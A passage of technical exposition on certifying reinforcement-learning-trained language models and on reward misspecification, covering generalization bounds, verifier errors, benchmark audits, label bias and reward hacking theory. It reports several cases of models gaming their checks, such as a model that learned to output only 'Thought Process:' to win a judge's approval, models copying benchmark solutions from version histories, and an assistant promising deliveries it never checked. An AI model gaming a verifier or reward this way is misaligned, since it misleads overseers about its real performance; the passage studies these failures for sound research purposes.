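The certificate for the 2.5 million database questions covers only further questions about a similar mix of the same 16,583 databases, which average about 150 questions each. A bound for new databases would have to count each database as one case, and the penalty would then exceed 40 points. The bound also treats the base model as fixed in advance, so the prompts must be independent of it. Some prompts come from public benchmarks, and if Qwen3.5-4B saw those questions and answers during its original training, the theorem does not strictly apply.

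The choice of score is more flexible. Zhu and colleagues note that the reward in the bound need not match the reward used in training, because the proof uses only the description length of the update and its measured score. For database queries, they trained with a reward that gave −1 for malformed answers, but certified plain accuracy. The company with the parcel assistant could likewise train on its reward model's scores but certify something a program can check in the logs, such as how often the assistant opens the order record before it promises a delivery date.

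However, the bound applies only to a score that someone can compute. It can certify performance on the true objective r* only if the developers can measure r*, and the evaluators' approval of the assistant's replies does not measure it.

### Correcting for a wrong verifier

A verifier can wrongly reject a correct answer or wrongly accept an incorrect one. Let p be the share of the model's answers that the verifier accepts, a the share that it wrongly accepts and b the share that it wrongly rejects, all out of the total number of answers. The true accuracy θ is then

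θ = p − a + b

Since b can't be negative, θ is at least p − a. If B is a certified lower limit for p, it follows that

θ ≥ B − a

Wrong rejections make the certificate more cautious than necessary, but wrong acceptances have to be subtracted.

The correction requires the number of wrongly accepted answers as a share of all answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a verifier accepts 700 of 1,000 answers, that 50 of these are wrong, and that 30 of the rejected answers are right. The true accuracy is 68%. The 50 errors are 5% of all answers, so the correction subtracts 5 points from the 70% acceptance rate to give a lower limit of 65%. The same errors are 7% of the accepted answers and 16% of the wrong answers. Published error rates use all three denominators.

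*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, that corrects for both kinds of error when a language model acts as the verifier. Let q₁ be the probability that the verifier accepts a correct answer and q₀ the probability that it rejects a wrong one. Then p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ), and therefore

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, q₁ is 650/680 and q₀ is 270/320, and the formula returns 68%. In practice, developers have to estimate these rates from answers that people have also graded. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) stresses that the confidence interval must account for the uncertainty in both the graded and the ungraded sample.

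The lower limit B − a needs less information. Graders can take a random sample of the model's answers and check only those the verifier accepted. If they find no wrong acceptances in a sample of 1,000 answers, a is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. Combined with a 95% certificate for B, this gives a lower limit for θ with at least 90% confidence.

### How often verifiers are wrong

In their survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that programs that check mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. At least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they accept on average only 86% to 93% of correct answers. They may, for instance, fail to recognize that 1/2 equals 0.5. The correction for Zhu and colleagues' mathematics certificate is therefore probably small. The comparison with the base model is less secure, since part of the gain may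 come from learning to write answers in a form that the verifier recognizes.

Tests for computer programs can reject correct programs and accept incorrect ones, as two audits by the AI company OpenAI show. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix 500 real software problems and runs tests on each fix. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests demanded details that the task did not mention. One test, for example, imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not part of the task.

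These flaws cause wrong rejections. The audit was unlikely to find many wrong acceptances, because it selected problems on which a model often failed. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, took the accepted fixes of three coding tools on the same benchmark and ran all the developers' tests, instead of only the test files changed along with the fix. On average, 7.8% of the fixes failed. Wang and colleagues then generated further tests and found that 29.6% of the fixes behaved differently from the developers' own solution. They examined 77 of these by hand and judged 28.6% to be certainly incorrect. They estimated that 11% of accepted fixes were wrong, which inflated the tools' reported success rates by about 6 points. With those 6 points subtracted, a certified 60% for such a tool would support a claim of about 54%.

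OpenAI initially recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Many again have overly strict tests, but others have tests that check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. AI agents reviewing the tasks under human supervision put 4.1% in this second category, and human engineers named it as the most common problem for 9.4%. Neither percentage can be used as the value of a, because both count tasks rather than answers, and a model may still produce a complete fix for a task with a weak test.

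A model may also pass a test without showing the skill that the developers care about. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

The rate a must come from the answers of the model being certified. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of wrong answers that a verifier caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them became stronger. Training can also teach a model to trigger the verifier's errors. In another study, a language model acting as judge tended to accept answers that began with typical openings for a line of reasoning. By the end of training against this judge, 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". A compression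 bound does not protect against this, because "always write this phrase" has a very short description. The bound could certify a high score with a small penalty while the true accuracy was close to zero.

### Certificates from fresh data

Developers can also certify a verifier's score with an independent test set. Zhu and colleagues prove a version of this for prompts from a different domain. The terms for the description length disappear, and the penalty is

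(1 + 1/√n) · √(log(2/δ) / 2m)

With 4,096 fresh prompts, 64 replies to each and δ = 0.05, this is 2.4 points, whatever the size of the update. Such a certificate could also be computed for the teacher. Zhu and colleagues tested each student this way on the other three domains and got non-vacuous lower bounds on accuracy for all twelve combinations. Nine of these bounds were above the base model's accuracy. In the worst case, a student trained on database queries had a guaranteed mathematics accuracy 4 points below the base model's.

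A held-out certificate would have been tighter even in the training domains. Each training run had 200 steps of 64 prompts, so it used at most 12,800 prompts, less than 3% of the mathematics set. Testing on 4,096 prompts that no run had used would have reduced the mathematics penalty from 10.9 points to 2.4. The compression bound, however, holds for every possible update at once, so developers can compare as many updates as they like on the same data. It also helps to explain why the models generalize. The held-out test gives stronger evidence about the accuracy of one finished model, and that evidence is easier to obtain.

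Researchers have developed similar guarantees for agents that act in simulated or physical environments. In *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning*, Kostas, Chandak and colleagues (2021) treat each environment as a draw from a distribution. Their algorithms train an agent in some environments and give probabilistic guarantees that it will behave safely in others from the same distribution, for several definitions of safety. The number of environments limits the precision of these guarantees, however long the agent spends in each. With 100 held-out environments and a score between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.12 at 95% confidence.

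In *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025) combine the two approaches for simulated robots that learn to move. They run a finished policy for a small number of evaluation episodes, split the results into portions and use the earlier portions to choose the PAC-Bayes weights for the later ones. They consider the resulting bounds tight enough for practical use. The bounds are on the total reward the policy collects, so any mistake in the reward function carries over to them.

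The formula for a held-out set applies only if the model has not seen the test data in training. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. The models had evidently seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training, so a high score on those tasks may reflect memory.

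The same formula works with human grades instead of the verifier's scores. If people grade one reply to each of 1,000 fresh prompts, a one-sided 95% limit on the model's expected grade lies within 3.9 points of the average grade. This requires no compression or correction for the verifier. The remaining assumption is that the grades reflect what the designers want.

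## Errors in the objective that more data does not remove

Human grades and verifier scores both stand in for the true objective r*. Let r̄ be the average label that a source would give each case if it labelled that case many times. Let F be the class of functions available in training, r_F the member of F closest to r̄, and r̂ the function that training returns. The error of r̂ then splits into three parts:

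r̂ − r* = (r̂ − r_F) + (r_F − r̄) + (r̄ − r*)

The difference r̂ − r_F is *sampling error*, which shrinks as the sample grows. The difference r_F − r̄ is *approximation error*, which comes from the limits of the class. The difference r̄ − r* is *specification bias*, the gap between what the label source reports on average and what the designers want. This bias does not depend on the sample size or the class.

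Suppose evaluators label answers as right or wrong, and their only mistake is to approve every answer that is false but persuasive. Such answers make up 3% of the total. Training searches a class of 2^100 rules, which includes the evaluators' own, and finds one that matches all m labels in the sample. With 99% confidence, that rule disagrees with the evaluators on at most a fraction 73.9/m of new answers, so its true error rate is within 73.9/m of their 3%.

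| Labels | Disagreement with the evaluators | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | at most 0.74% | 2.26% to 3.74% |
| 1,000,000 | at most 0.0074% | 2.99% to 3.01% |
| 100,000,000 | at most 0.00007% | 3.00% |

More labels only bring the error rate closer to 3%. The correct rule disagrees with 3% of the labels, so the chance that it fits the whole sample falls from 4.8% with 100 labels to about 0.01% with 300.

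### Random errors in labels

Mistakes that don't depend on the answer are far less harmful, as the parcel example with 10% random errors showed. If there are two possible labels and evaluators flip the right one with probability ρ, a policy's measured risk is

R = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)R*

As long as ρ is below one half, a learner can find the best policy without knowing ρ. But the difference in risk between two policies shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ρ, so telling them apart takes about 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many labels. That is 1.6 times as many at ρ = 0.1 and 25 times as many at ρ = 0.4.

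If evaluators approve wrong answers and reject right ones at different rates, the developer has to know both rates. Suppose evaluators approve 30% of wrong answers and reject 10% of right ones, at random in both cases. An answer that is right with probability p then gets approval with probability 0.3 + 0.6p. Better answers still get more approval, but a learner that accepts whatever evaluators approve more than half the time will accept every answer with p above one third. The developer can correct this by raising the cutoff to 60%.

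This correction works because the evaluators' mistakes are independent of everything else about the answer. If evaluators make mistakes only on persuasive falsehoods, we can't correct for those mistakes with a single error rate.

### A class that lacks the true function

Approximation error can cause regret even when the labels are right on average. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study a reward model trained on numerical ratings. A reference policy writes N_a replies to each of N_x prompts, which gives N = N_x·N_a ratings with zero-mean noise. A *pointwise* method fits the ratings, and a *pairwise* method fits the differences between ratings of replies to the same prompt.

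For the upper bounds, Lee and colleagues assume that the true reward is f*(x, a) + b(x), where f* belongs to F and b depends only on the prompt. For example, b may be high for easy questions, where every reply rates well. It has no effect on which reply is best, but a class that can't represent it is misspecified. Let ε be the mean squared error of the best function in F, M the largest absolute prediction in F, R_max the largest possible rating, and σ² a limit on the variance of the noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared error in predicting how replies to the same prompt differ from their average is at most

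- 2ε + ((22M² + 4M·R_max)/N_x + 18σ²/N) · log(|F|/δ) for the pointwise method
- (8/3) · (7M²/N_x + (12σ² + 8M·R_max)/N) · log(2|F|/δ) for the pairwise method

With enough prompts, every term except 2ε goes to zero. The pairwise bound has no such term because b cancels when the method subtracts one rating from another.

Lee and colleagues give an example in which this decides the outcome. Two equally common prompts each have the same two possible replies, rated from 0 to 1. The first reply is rated 1/8 higher than the second on both prompts, and each reply is rated 3/4 higher on the first prompt than on the second. The reference policy gives the better reply a quarter of the time on the first prompt and three quarters of the time on the second. The better reply therefore averages 5/16 in the data and the worse one 9/16.

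The class contains two functions, f* and one that predicts these averages. The averages fit the ratings better, with a mean squared error of 0.11 compared with 0.28 for f*. The pointwise method therefore learns to prefer the worse reply for both prompts, which gives a regret of 1/8. Its chance of avoiding this mistake is at most e^(−25N_x/288), or about 0.02% with 100 prompts. With two or more replies per prompt, the pairwise method gets the ranking wrong with probability at most (5/8)^N_x.

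In an experiment with 1,000 real prompts, three reward models each supplied ratings of the replies. Once there were at least 64 rated replies per training prompt, the pairwise method had lower regret than the pointwise method for all three models. At 512 replies, its regret was 9.7% to 24% lower. The pointwise method did better in simulations where the class of reward functions contained the true reward.

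Subtracting ratings removes only errors that are the same for every reply to a prompt. For other errors, Lee and colleagues prove a lower bound that applies to every possible learner. Let C be a coverage coefficient, here the average over prompts of 1/π_ref(a|x) for the reply a that the reference policy gives least often, among those that some function in F would choose. For suitable values of C, N and ε, there are problems in which any learner's expected regret, for at least one possible true reward, is at least

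(1/48) · (√(Cε) + R_max·√(C log₂|F| / N))

More ratings shrink the second term but not √(Cε), which comes from misspecification. With C = 10, ε = 0.001 and a maximum rating of 1, √(Cε) is 0.1 before it is multiplied by the constant. The constant 1/48 is conservative. The proof gives 1/(4√2) for this term, so the expected regret is at least about 0.018 however many ratings are collected.

In the problems that prove this, every function in F gives the same score to both replies to certain prompts, although one reply is slightly better. There are so many of these prompts that the data contain very little information about each. Their number may have to grow with N, so the result does not rule out success in one fixed environment as the data grow. A learner that is not restricted to F might eventually work out the better reply to each prompt from the ratings, because they are correct on average,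 but it could not do this from biased labels.

### Why the labels do not reveal their own bias

Suppose two companies collect identical labels. Customers of the first want true answers, but its evaluators mistakenly approve persuasive falsehoods. Customers of the second want exactly what the evaluators approve, so its labels contain no mistakes. Any learner that has only the labels behaves the same way at both companies. But the right label differs between them for 3% of answers, and the learner's decision on each of these is wrong at one company or the other. Its two error rates therefore add up to at least 3%, so it errs on at least 1.5% of answers at one of the companies. This holds for any algorithm and any number of labels.

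Comparing evaluators with one another exposes the mistakes they make separately, but not the ones they share. To find shared mistakes, the company needs information from another source. If someone can check answers against the facts, for instance by opening the order record in the parcel case, checking 100 randomly chosen answers gives a 95% chance of finding at least one persuasive falsehood. If nobody can, the company has to rely on assumptions about how its evaluators go wrong.

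*Inverse reinforcement learning* makes such assumptions explicit. It infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, and we can treat labelling as a kind of behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all of the person's biases and limitations. The learner is given the exact policy π = p(R) and must infer R. Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. This is true because p can be the planner that returns π for every input.

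If evaluators approve a promise of delivery that nobody checked, at least three explanations predict the same labels. The evaluators may value reassurance and be choosing well, they may value accuracy and have been fooled, or they may even want customers to have a bad experience and be mistaken about what causes one.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's policy π does not reliably identify their reward. Any planner and reward that together produce π can be used to compute it, so their description can't be much shorter than that of π. Some absurd explanations are almost that short. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that always returns π. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever action π takes and assumes that the person always maximizes immediate reward. A realistic account of human biases and desires would be longer. Every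 explanation also has an inverted version of nearly the same length, in which the person has the opposite preferences and the planner reverses them before choosing actions. The argument assumes that length is measured in a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could make any chosen explanation short.

If the reward could be anything, the possible regret is large. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that for every policy, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest possible regret. For example, with two actions and rewards between −1 and 1, always choosing the first action can have a regret of 2 in a single step, and choosing by coin flip can have a regret of 1.

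These results apply to a learner that considers every conceivable planner. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions" about people's rewards or planning that it can't get from observation. They note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions. For example, assuming that evaluators usually recognize a plainly wrong answer would rule out the inverted explanation. The remaining question is how accurate the assumptions must be.

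### A slightly wrong model of behaviour

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies a learner that assumes people behave according to a model f when they follow a different model g. Each model maps a reward function to a policy. In the common *Boltzmann-rational* model, a person picks action a with probability proportional to e^(βQ(a)), where Q(a) is the value of taking a and then acting optimally. A larger β means the person picks the best action more reliably.

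To compare reward functions, Skalse and Abate use a distance d between 0 and 1. It is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. They call f *ε-robust to misspecification with g* if it meets four conditions:

1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε.
2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε.
3. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce.
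4. The models f and g are different.

The main requirement, in the first condition, is that if the learner finds a reward R₁ that explains the behaviour under its assumed model, R₁ must be close to the person's real reward R₂.

One of their theorems concerns the discount factor γ. It applies to models in which behaviour does not change under *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, for any function Φ. Over a whole sequence of steps these additions cancel, except for a constant that depends on the starting state, so they give no reason to act differently. The Boltzmann-rational model has this property. By the theorem, if the learner assumes γ₁ and the person uses γ₂ ≠ γ₁, the learner's model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. This holds however close the two factors are, and the only condition on the environment is that actions make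 some difference to what happens next. Two reward functions at a distance of 0.5 are almost unrelated.

Suppose a person with discount factor γ = 0.99 gets a reward of 0.5 for checking an order and nothing for skipping the check. A learner that assumes γ = 0.98 could explain this behaviour by a reward of 98.5 for checking and −100 one step later. With the learner's discount factor, the total is 98.5 − 98 = 0.5, which fits the behaviour exactly. With the person's real discount factor, the total is 98.5 − 99 = −0.5, so the inferred reward ranks checking below skipping. If the error in γ were a tenth as large, rewards about ten times as large would have the same effect.

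Skalse and Abate prove a similar theorem for a learner that is slightly wrong about how actions change the environment. But a wrong value of β, which describes how often people slip at random, does no harm because it only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive constant. Similarly, the learner did not need to know the exact rate of symmetric label noise.

The theorems describe the worst case. They show that a small error in the behavioural model doesn't guarantee a small error in the reward, but not how large the reward error typically is. A learner that prefers small rewards would choose 0.5 over the combination of 98.5 and −100. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidate reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward.

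Designers who write a reward themselves may be wrong about the agent's situation. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) describe an agent that can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor has confused the switches and rewards pressing the wrong one. They use this example to prove that sometimes no reward function both looks right to the supervisor and produces the outcome the supervisor wants. The proof assumes that rewards attach only to actions and that the agent can't act after it reaches an end state. Without that restriction, the supervisor could have rewarded arriving in the safe state, which would have worked despite the confusion.

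### Students that outperform their supervisors

A learner need not copy all of its supervisor's mistakes. In an experiment by Burns and colleagues, GPT-4 learned from labels that the much weaker GPT-2 had produced, and on a variety of tasks it outperformed GPT-2, though it did not fully match a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, offer a theorem that explains such results. Let w be the supervisor's function, v the true one and s the student's, and let D be the mean squared difference between two functions. The theorem states that

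D(s, v) ≤ D(w, v) − D(s, w)

The student's error is smaller than the supervisor's by at least D(s, w), the *misfit* between the student and the labels, if three conditions hold. The student's class F must be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. F must also contain v, and s must be the member of F closest to w on the whole distribution.

The proof is a version of the Pythagorean theorem. Because F is convex, moving a small fraction t of the way from s to v gives a function that is still in F, so it cannot be closer to w than s is. Expanding the squares gives t²·D(s, v) + 2t·E[(v − s)(s − w)] ≥ 0. Dividing by t and letting t go to zero shows that E[(v − s)(s − w)] ≥ 0. Since D(w, v) equals D(s, v) + D(s, w) plus twice that expectation, D(w, v) ≥ D(s, v) + D(s, w).

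We can apply this to the persuasive answers. Suppose that 50% of answers are right, 47% are plainly false and 3% are false but persuasive. The evaluators score these 1, 0 and 1, so their mean squared error is 0.03. A student that can distinguish right answers from false ones, but not persuasive falsehoods from plain ones, must give all false answers the same score. The score that best fits the evaluators' labels is 0.03/0.50 = 0.06. The student's error is then 0.5 × 0.06² = 0.0018, and its misfit to the labels is 0.0282. In this example, the approximation error cancels most of the specification bias, removing 94% of the evaluators' error. If the student accepts only answers that score above one half, it makes no mistakes.

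If the student can also recognize persuasiveness, it can give the three kinds of answer separate scores and fit the labels exactly with 1, 0 and 1. All three conditions of the theorem still hold, but the misfit is zero, so the guaranteed gain is zero, and the student's error is 0.03. The earlier gain depended on F containing the truth but not the evaluators' mistake, and F now contains both. A more capable model is more likely to be able to represent the truth, but also what persuades people.

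In experiments on synthetic and real data, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain roughly matched the misfit. They also relax two of the conditions. Letting F come only within a squared error of ε of the truth, and letting the student learn from n labels, adds terms of order √ε and n^(−1/4) to the bound. The second term falls slowly. If its constant were 1, reducing it to 0.01 would take 100 million labels. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the theorem to classification with cross-entropy loss. For classes that are not convex, they prove a similar result for weighted averages of k models, with an extra error term that vanishes as k grows.

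Other theoretical work attributes such gains to similarity between cases. If most answers that resemble a mislabelled one have correct labels, a student that has to treat similar answers alike will correct the mistake. This works for scattered errors, but when evaluators approve every persuasive falsehood, the answers most similar to a mislabelled one are probably mislabelled too.

Developers can measure the misfit without knowing any true labels, but the theorem lets them infer bias in the labels from it only if F contains the truth. At the second of the two companies, the evaluators are right about every answer, yet the student that can't recognize persuasiveness has the same misfit of 0.0282. That misfit is the student's own error, and training has made the student worse than its supervisors.

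## How an error in the objective becomes a loss in outcomes

The loss from a wrong proxy depends on where its errors lie and which policies the optimizer can reach. If the proxy is close to the true objective for every available policy, the policy that maximizes the proxy is nearly optimal under the true objective. Training only makes the proxy close on average over the data, which is a much weaker condition.

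### A proxy that is close for every policy

Let J(π) be the true value of a policy π and Ĵ(π) its value according to the proxy. Let Δ be the largest gap between the two over all available policies. If π* has the highest true value and π̂ the highest proxy value, the regret from choosing π̂ is

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle bracket is at most zero, because no policy has a higher proxy value than π̂. Each of the other two is at most Δ, so the regret is at most 2Δ. The same steps led from the finite-class bound to a limit of 2ε, but ε covered only sampling error, while Δ includes every kind of error, including specification bias.

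The limit can't be improved without further assumptions. Suppose two policies have true values of 0.6 and 0.4, and the proxy underrates the better one and overrates the worse one, each by slightly more than 0.1. The worse policy then has the higher proxy score, and choosing it gives a regret of 0.2.

If we keep the signs of the errors, the same equation shows that the regret is at most the proxy's error for π̂ minus its error for π*. A proxy that overrates every policy by the same amount therefore causes no regret. In the parcel example, the reward model overrates the unchecked promise by 0.8 and underrates looking up the order by 0.1, so the regret is at most 0.9. The actual regret is 0.7.

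For an agent that acts many times, errors in the reward add up. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. If the proxy reward is within 0.01 of the true reward at every step, the two totals differ by at most 0.01 × 100 = 1 for any policy. The regret is then at most 2 out of 100, regardless of how extensive the optimizer's search is or how unusual the resulting policy is.

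This condition is hard to meet because the proxy must be this accurate in every situation the agent could reach, including those without any data. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) notes that researchers in robust decision-making have studied proxies that meet such a condition.

### Errors in a value function

Some agents choose actions with an estimated value function, and an error there can cost far more than an error of the same relative size in the reward. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, consider an agent that knows the rewards and the effects of its actions. It has an estimate V̂ of V*, the value of each state for an agent that acts optimally from there on. In every state it takes the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and γ times the expected V̂ of the next state. If V̂ is within ε of V* in every state, the agent's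 loss of value is at most

2γε / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the bound is 198. The error is 1% of the range of possible values, but the bound is vacuous because no policy can lose more than 100. To guarantee a loss of at most 2, V̂ would have to be within about 0.01 of V* everywhere.

The proof starts from the state with the largest loss, L. The agent chooses an action there that looks at least as good as the optimal one under V̂. Replacing V̂ with V* changes the value of each action by at most γε, so the chosen action is worse than the optimal one by at most 2γε if the agent acts optimally afterwards. But the agent keeps using V̂, so it can lose up to L more from the next state on, discounted by γ. Therefore L ≤ 2γε + γL, which gives L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ). The 2Δ limit does not apply because V̂ assigns values to states, not whole policies, and the agent can make the same mistake each time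 it uses V̂ to choose an action.

Suppose the parcel assistant gets an endless series of messages. For each one, it either checks the order and gets a reward of 0.98, or makes an unchecked promise and gets zero. Its choice has no effect on later messages, so V* is 0.98 / 0.01 = 98 after either action. If V̂ is 97.5 after a check and 98.5 after a promise, each estimate is off by 0.5. But checking then scores 0.98 + 0.99 × 97.5 = 97.505, and promising scores 0.99 × 98.5 = 97.515. The assistant therefore makes a promise every time, and its total reward is zero instead of 98.

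Singh and Yee also allow the rewards to be wrong by up to α, which adds 2α/(1 − γ) to the limit. For α = 0.01, this term is 2, the same figure as before. *Upper bounds on policy loss* gives a short proof of a related limit, 2ε/(1 − γ), for agents that estimate the value of each action directly. In this case, that limit is 200.

Computing ε requires knowing V*. Singh and Yee instead measure how much V̂ changes when the agent looks one step ahead and updates it. If the change is at most δ in every state, ε is at most δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a change of 0.01 allows an ε as large as 1 and a loss as large as 198. This check uses the agent's own rewards, so it can't detect a mistake in them.

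Singh and Yee point out that a small loss does not always mean the policy succeeded. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 500 steps away, its discounted value with a discount factor of 0.99 is 0.99^500, or about 0.007. A policy that never reaches the goal therefore has a regret of only about 0.007.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Even a reward error that is small compared with the rewards themselves can produce the worst possible behaviour. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study proxies that mix up reward and value. A person who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. In the second case, a proxy that rewards vegetables themselves treats a means as an end.

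Formally, a proxy *conflates* reward and value to degree β if, apart from its scale and a constant, it equals

(1 − β)·r + β·V*

where β is above 0 and at most 1. V* is defined here for an agent that maximizes its average reward per step. It is the expected total by which the rewards from a given state onward exceed the best possible average.

In Marklund and colleagues' example, an agent moves between three states. It spends most of its time in a waiting state. An intermediate state has a reward of −1, and the agent has to pass through it to reach a goal with a large reward, after which it returns to the waiting state. We can set the reward for the goal to 20 and the chance of leaving the waiting state to 1% per step. The calculation then gives these values:

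| State | True reward | V* | Proxy with β = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | −0.4 | −0.03 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 18.3 | 0.35 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.4 | 19.96 |

A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or 0.19 per step, which is the best the agent can do. The worst it can do is stay in the intermediate state indefinitely, at −1 per step. Under the proxy, the full cycle earns 0.17 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 0.35. An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore stays there forever.

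The largest error in the proxy is 1.35, about 6% of the range between the lowest and highest rewards. The uniform limit on regret is twice that, or 2.7. The actual regret is 1.19, so the limit holds, but it excludes nothing because every policy's average reward per step lies between −1 and 0.19. The error is small compared with the reward for the goal, but large compared with the average reward the agent can achieve per step.

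The theorem generalizes this to any fixed degree of conflation, however slight. If the reward for the goal is large enough and the chance of leaving the waiting state is small enough, the policy that maximizes the proxy earns an average of −1.

Rewarding progress need not have this effect. Potential shaping adds a bonus when the agent enters a promising state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. Without discounting, staying in that state adds no further bonus, whereas a conflated reward adds the bonus again at every step.

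More data doesn't prevent conflation. In a common method of reward learning, people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the learner assumes they prefer the clip with more reward. But people may also prefer a clip because it ends in a promising position. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way between single moves from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, a learner with unlimited data ends up with the people's value function plus a constant. In the three-state example, maximizing that function gives an average of −1 whenever the reward for the goal is above about 1.01.

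In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) connects this result to an experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Researchers fitted a reward function to people's choices between clips, and the agent trained on it climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

The theorem applies only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever high-reward states are hard to revisit and the agent can stay in states with high value but low reward. They leave a general theorem to future work and say that real reward models are unlikely to match their definition exactly.

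### Proxies that never prefer a worse policy

A designer might want a proxy that is safe to maximize to any degree, so that true value never falls when proxy value rises. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions *hackable* if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, at 1 each. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the two rewards are unhackable. Any difference in proxy score is at least 1, and the kitchen changes the true score by at most 1, so it can cancel that difference but not reverse it. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the two rewards are hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning just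 the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more.

The first proxy also fails if the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, has a proxy value and a true value of 0.5. Always cleaning the kitchen has a proxy value of 0 but a true value of 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, two reward functions are unhackable over all stochastic policies only if they rank the policies identically or at least one gives every policy the same value. A useful proxy would therefore have to rank policies exactly as the true reward does.

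The proof is short if the agent can choose randomly between two policies at the start and follow the chosen one throughout. Suppose that two rewards are unhackable and that neither gives every policy the same value. Then one policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. Mixing these two policies in different proportions produces every value in between under each reward. For any other policy π, let a be the proportion of the best policy at which the mixture equals π under the first reward, and b the proportion at which it equals π under the second. If a and b differ, a mixture with a proportion halfway between a and b is better than π under one reward and worse under the other, which contradicts unhackability. So a equals b for every policy, and the two rewards produce the same ranking. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that choose actions based only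 on the current state, where mixing is harder.

The theorem still holds even if we consider only policies whose proxy value is within some fixed distance of the highest, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. But if the set of policies is finite and at least two of them lead to different behaviour, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

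The definition counts any reversal, however small, so a proxy within 0.01 of the true reward is usually hackable, although maximizing it loses at most 2 out of 100 in true value. *Correlated Proxies* calls the requirement too restrictive, and Skalse and colleagues describe it as arguably too strict. They suggest ignoring pairs of policies whose true values are nearly equal. They also stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to bad behaviour, because training may never reach the policies on which the two rewards disagree. Still, they conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and that developers should validate the resulting policy before deploying it.

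### A proxy that is close on average

Developers usually train a reward model to minimize its average error on replies from a reference policy. Suppose an agent has a million possible actions and the reference policy picks one uniformly at random. The proxy gives the correct reward for every action except one, which has a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 1. No other action has a reward above 0.9.

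The proxy's mean squared error is 1/1,000,000, and a test on 10,000 random actions would miss the error 99% of the time. But a policy that maximizes the proxy picks the wrong action every time, with a regret of 0.9. The uniform bound is useless here because the largest gap between the proxy and the true objective is 1.

A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10^100 different texts of 20 tokens each. Developers can check only a tiny fraction of these texts, so they can't establish that the reward model is accurate on every one.

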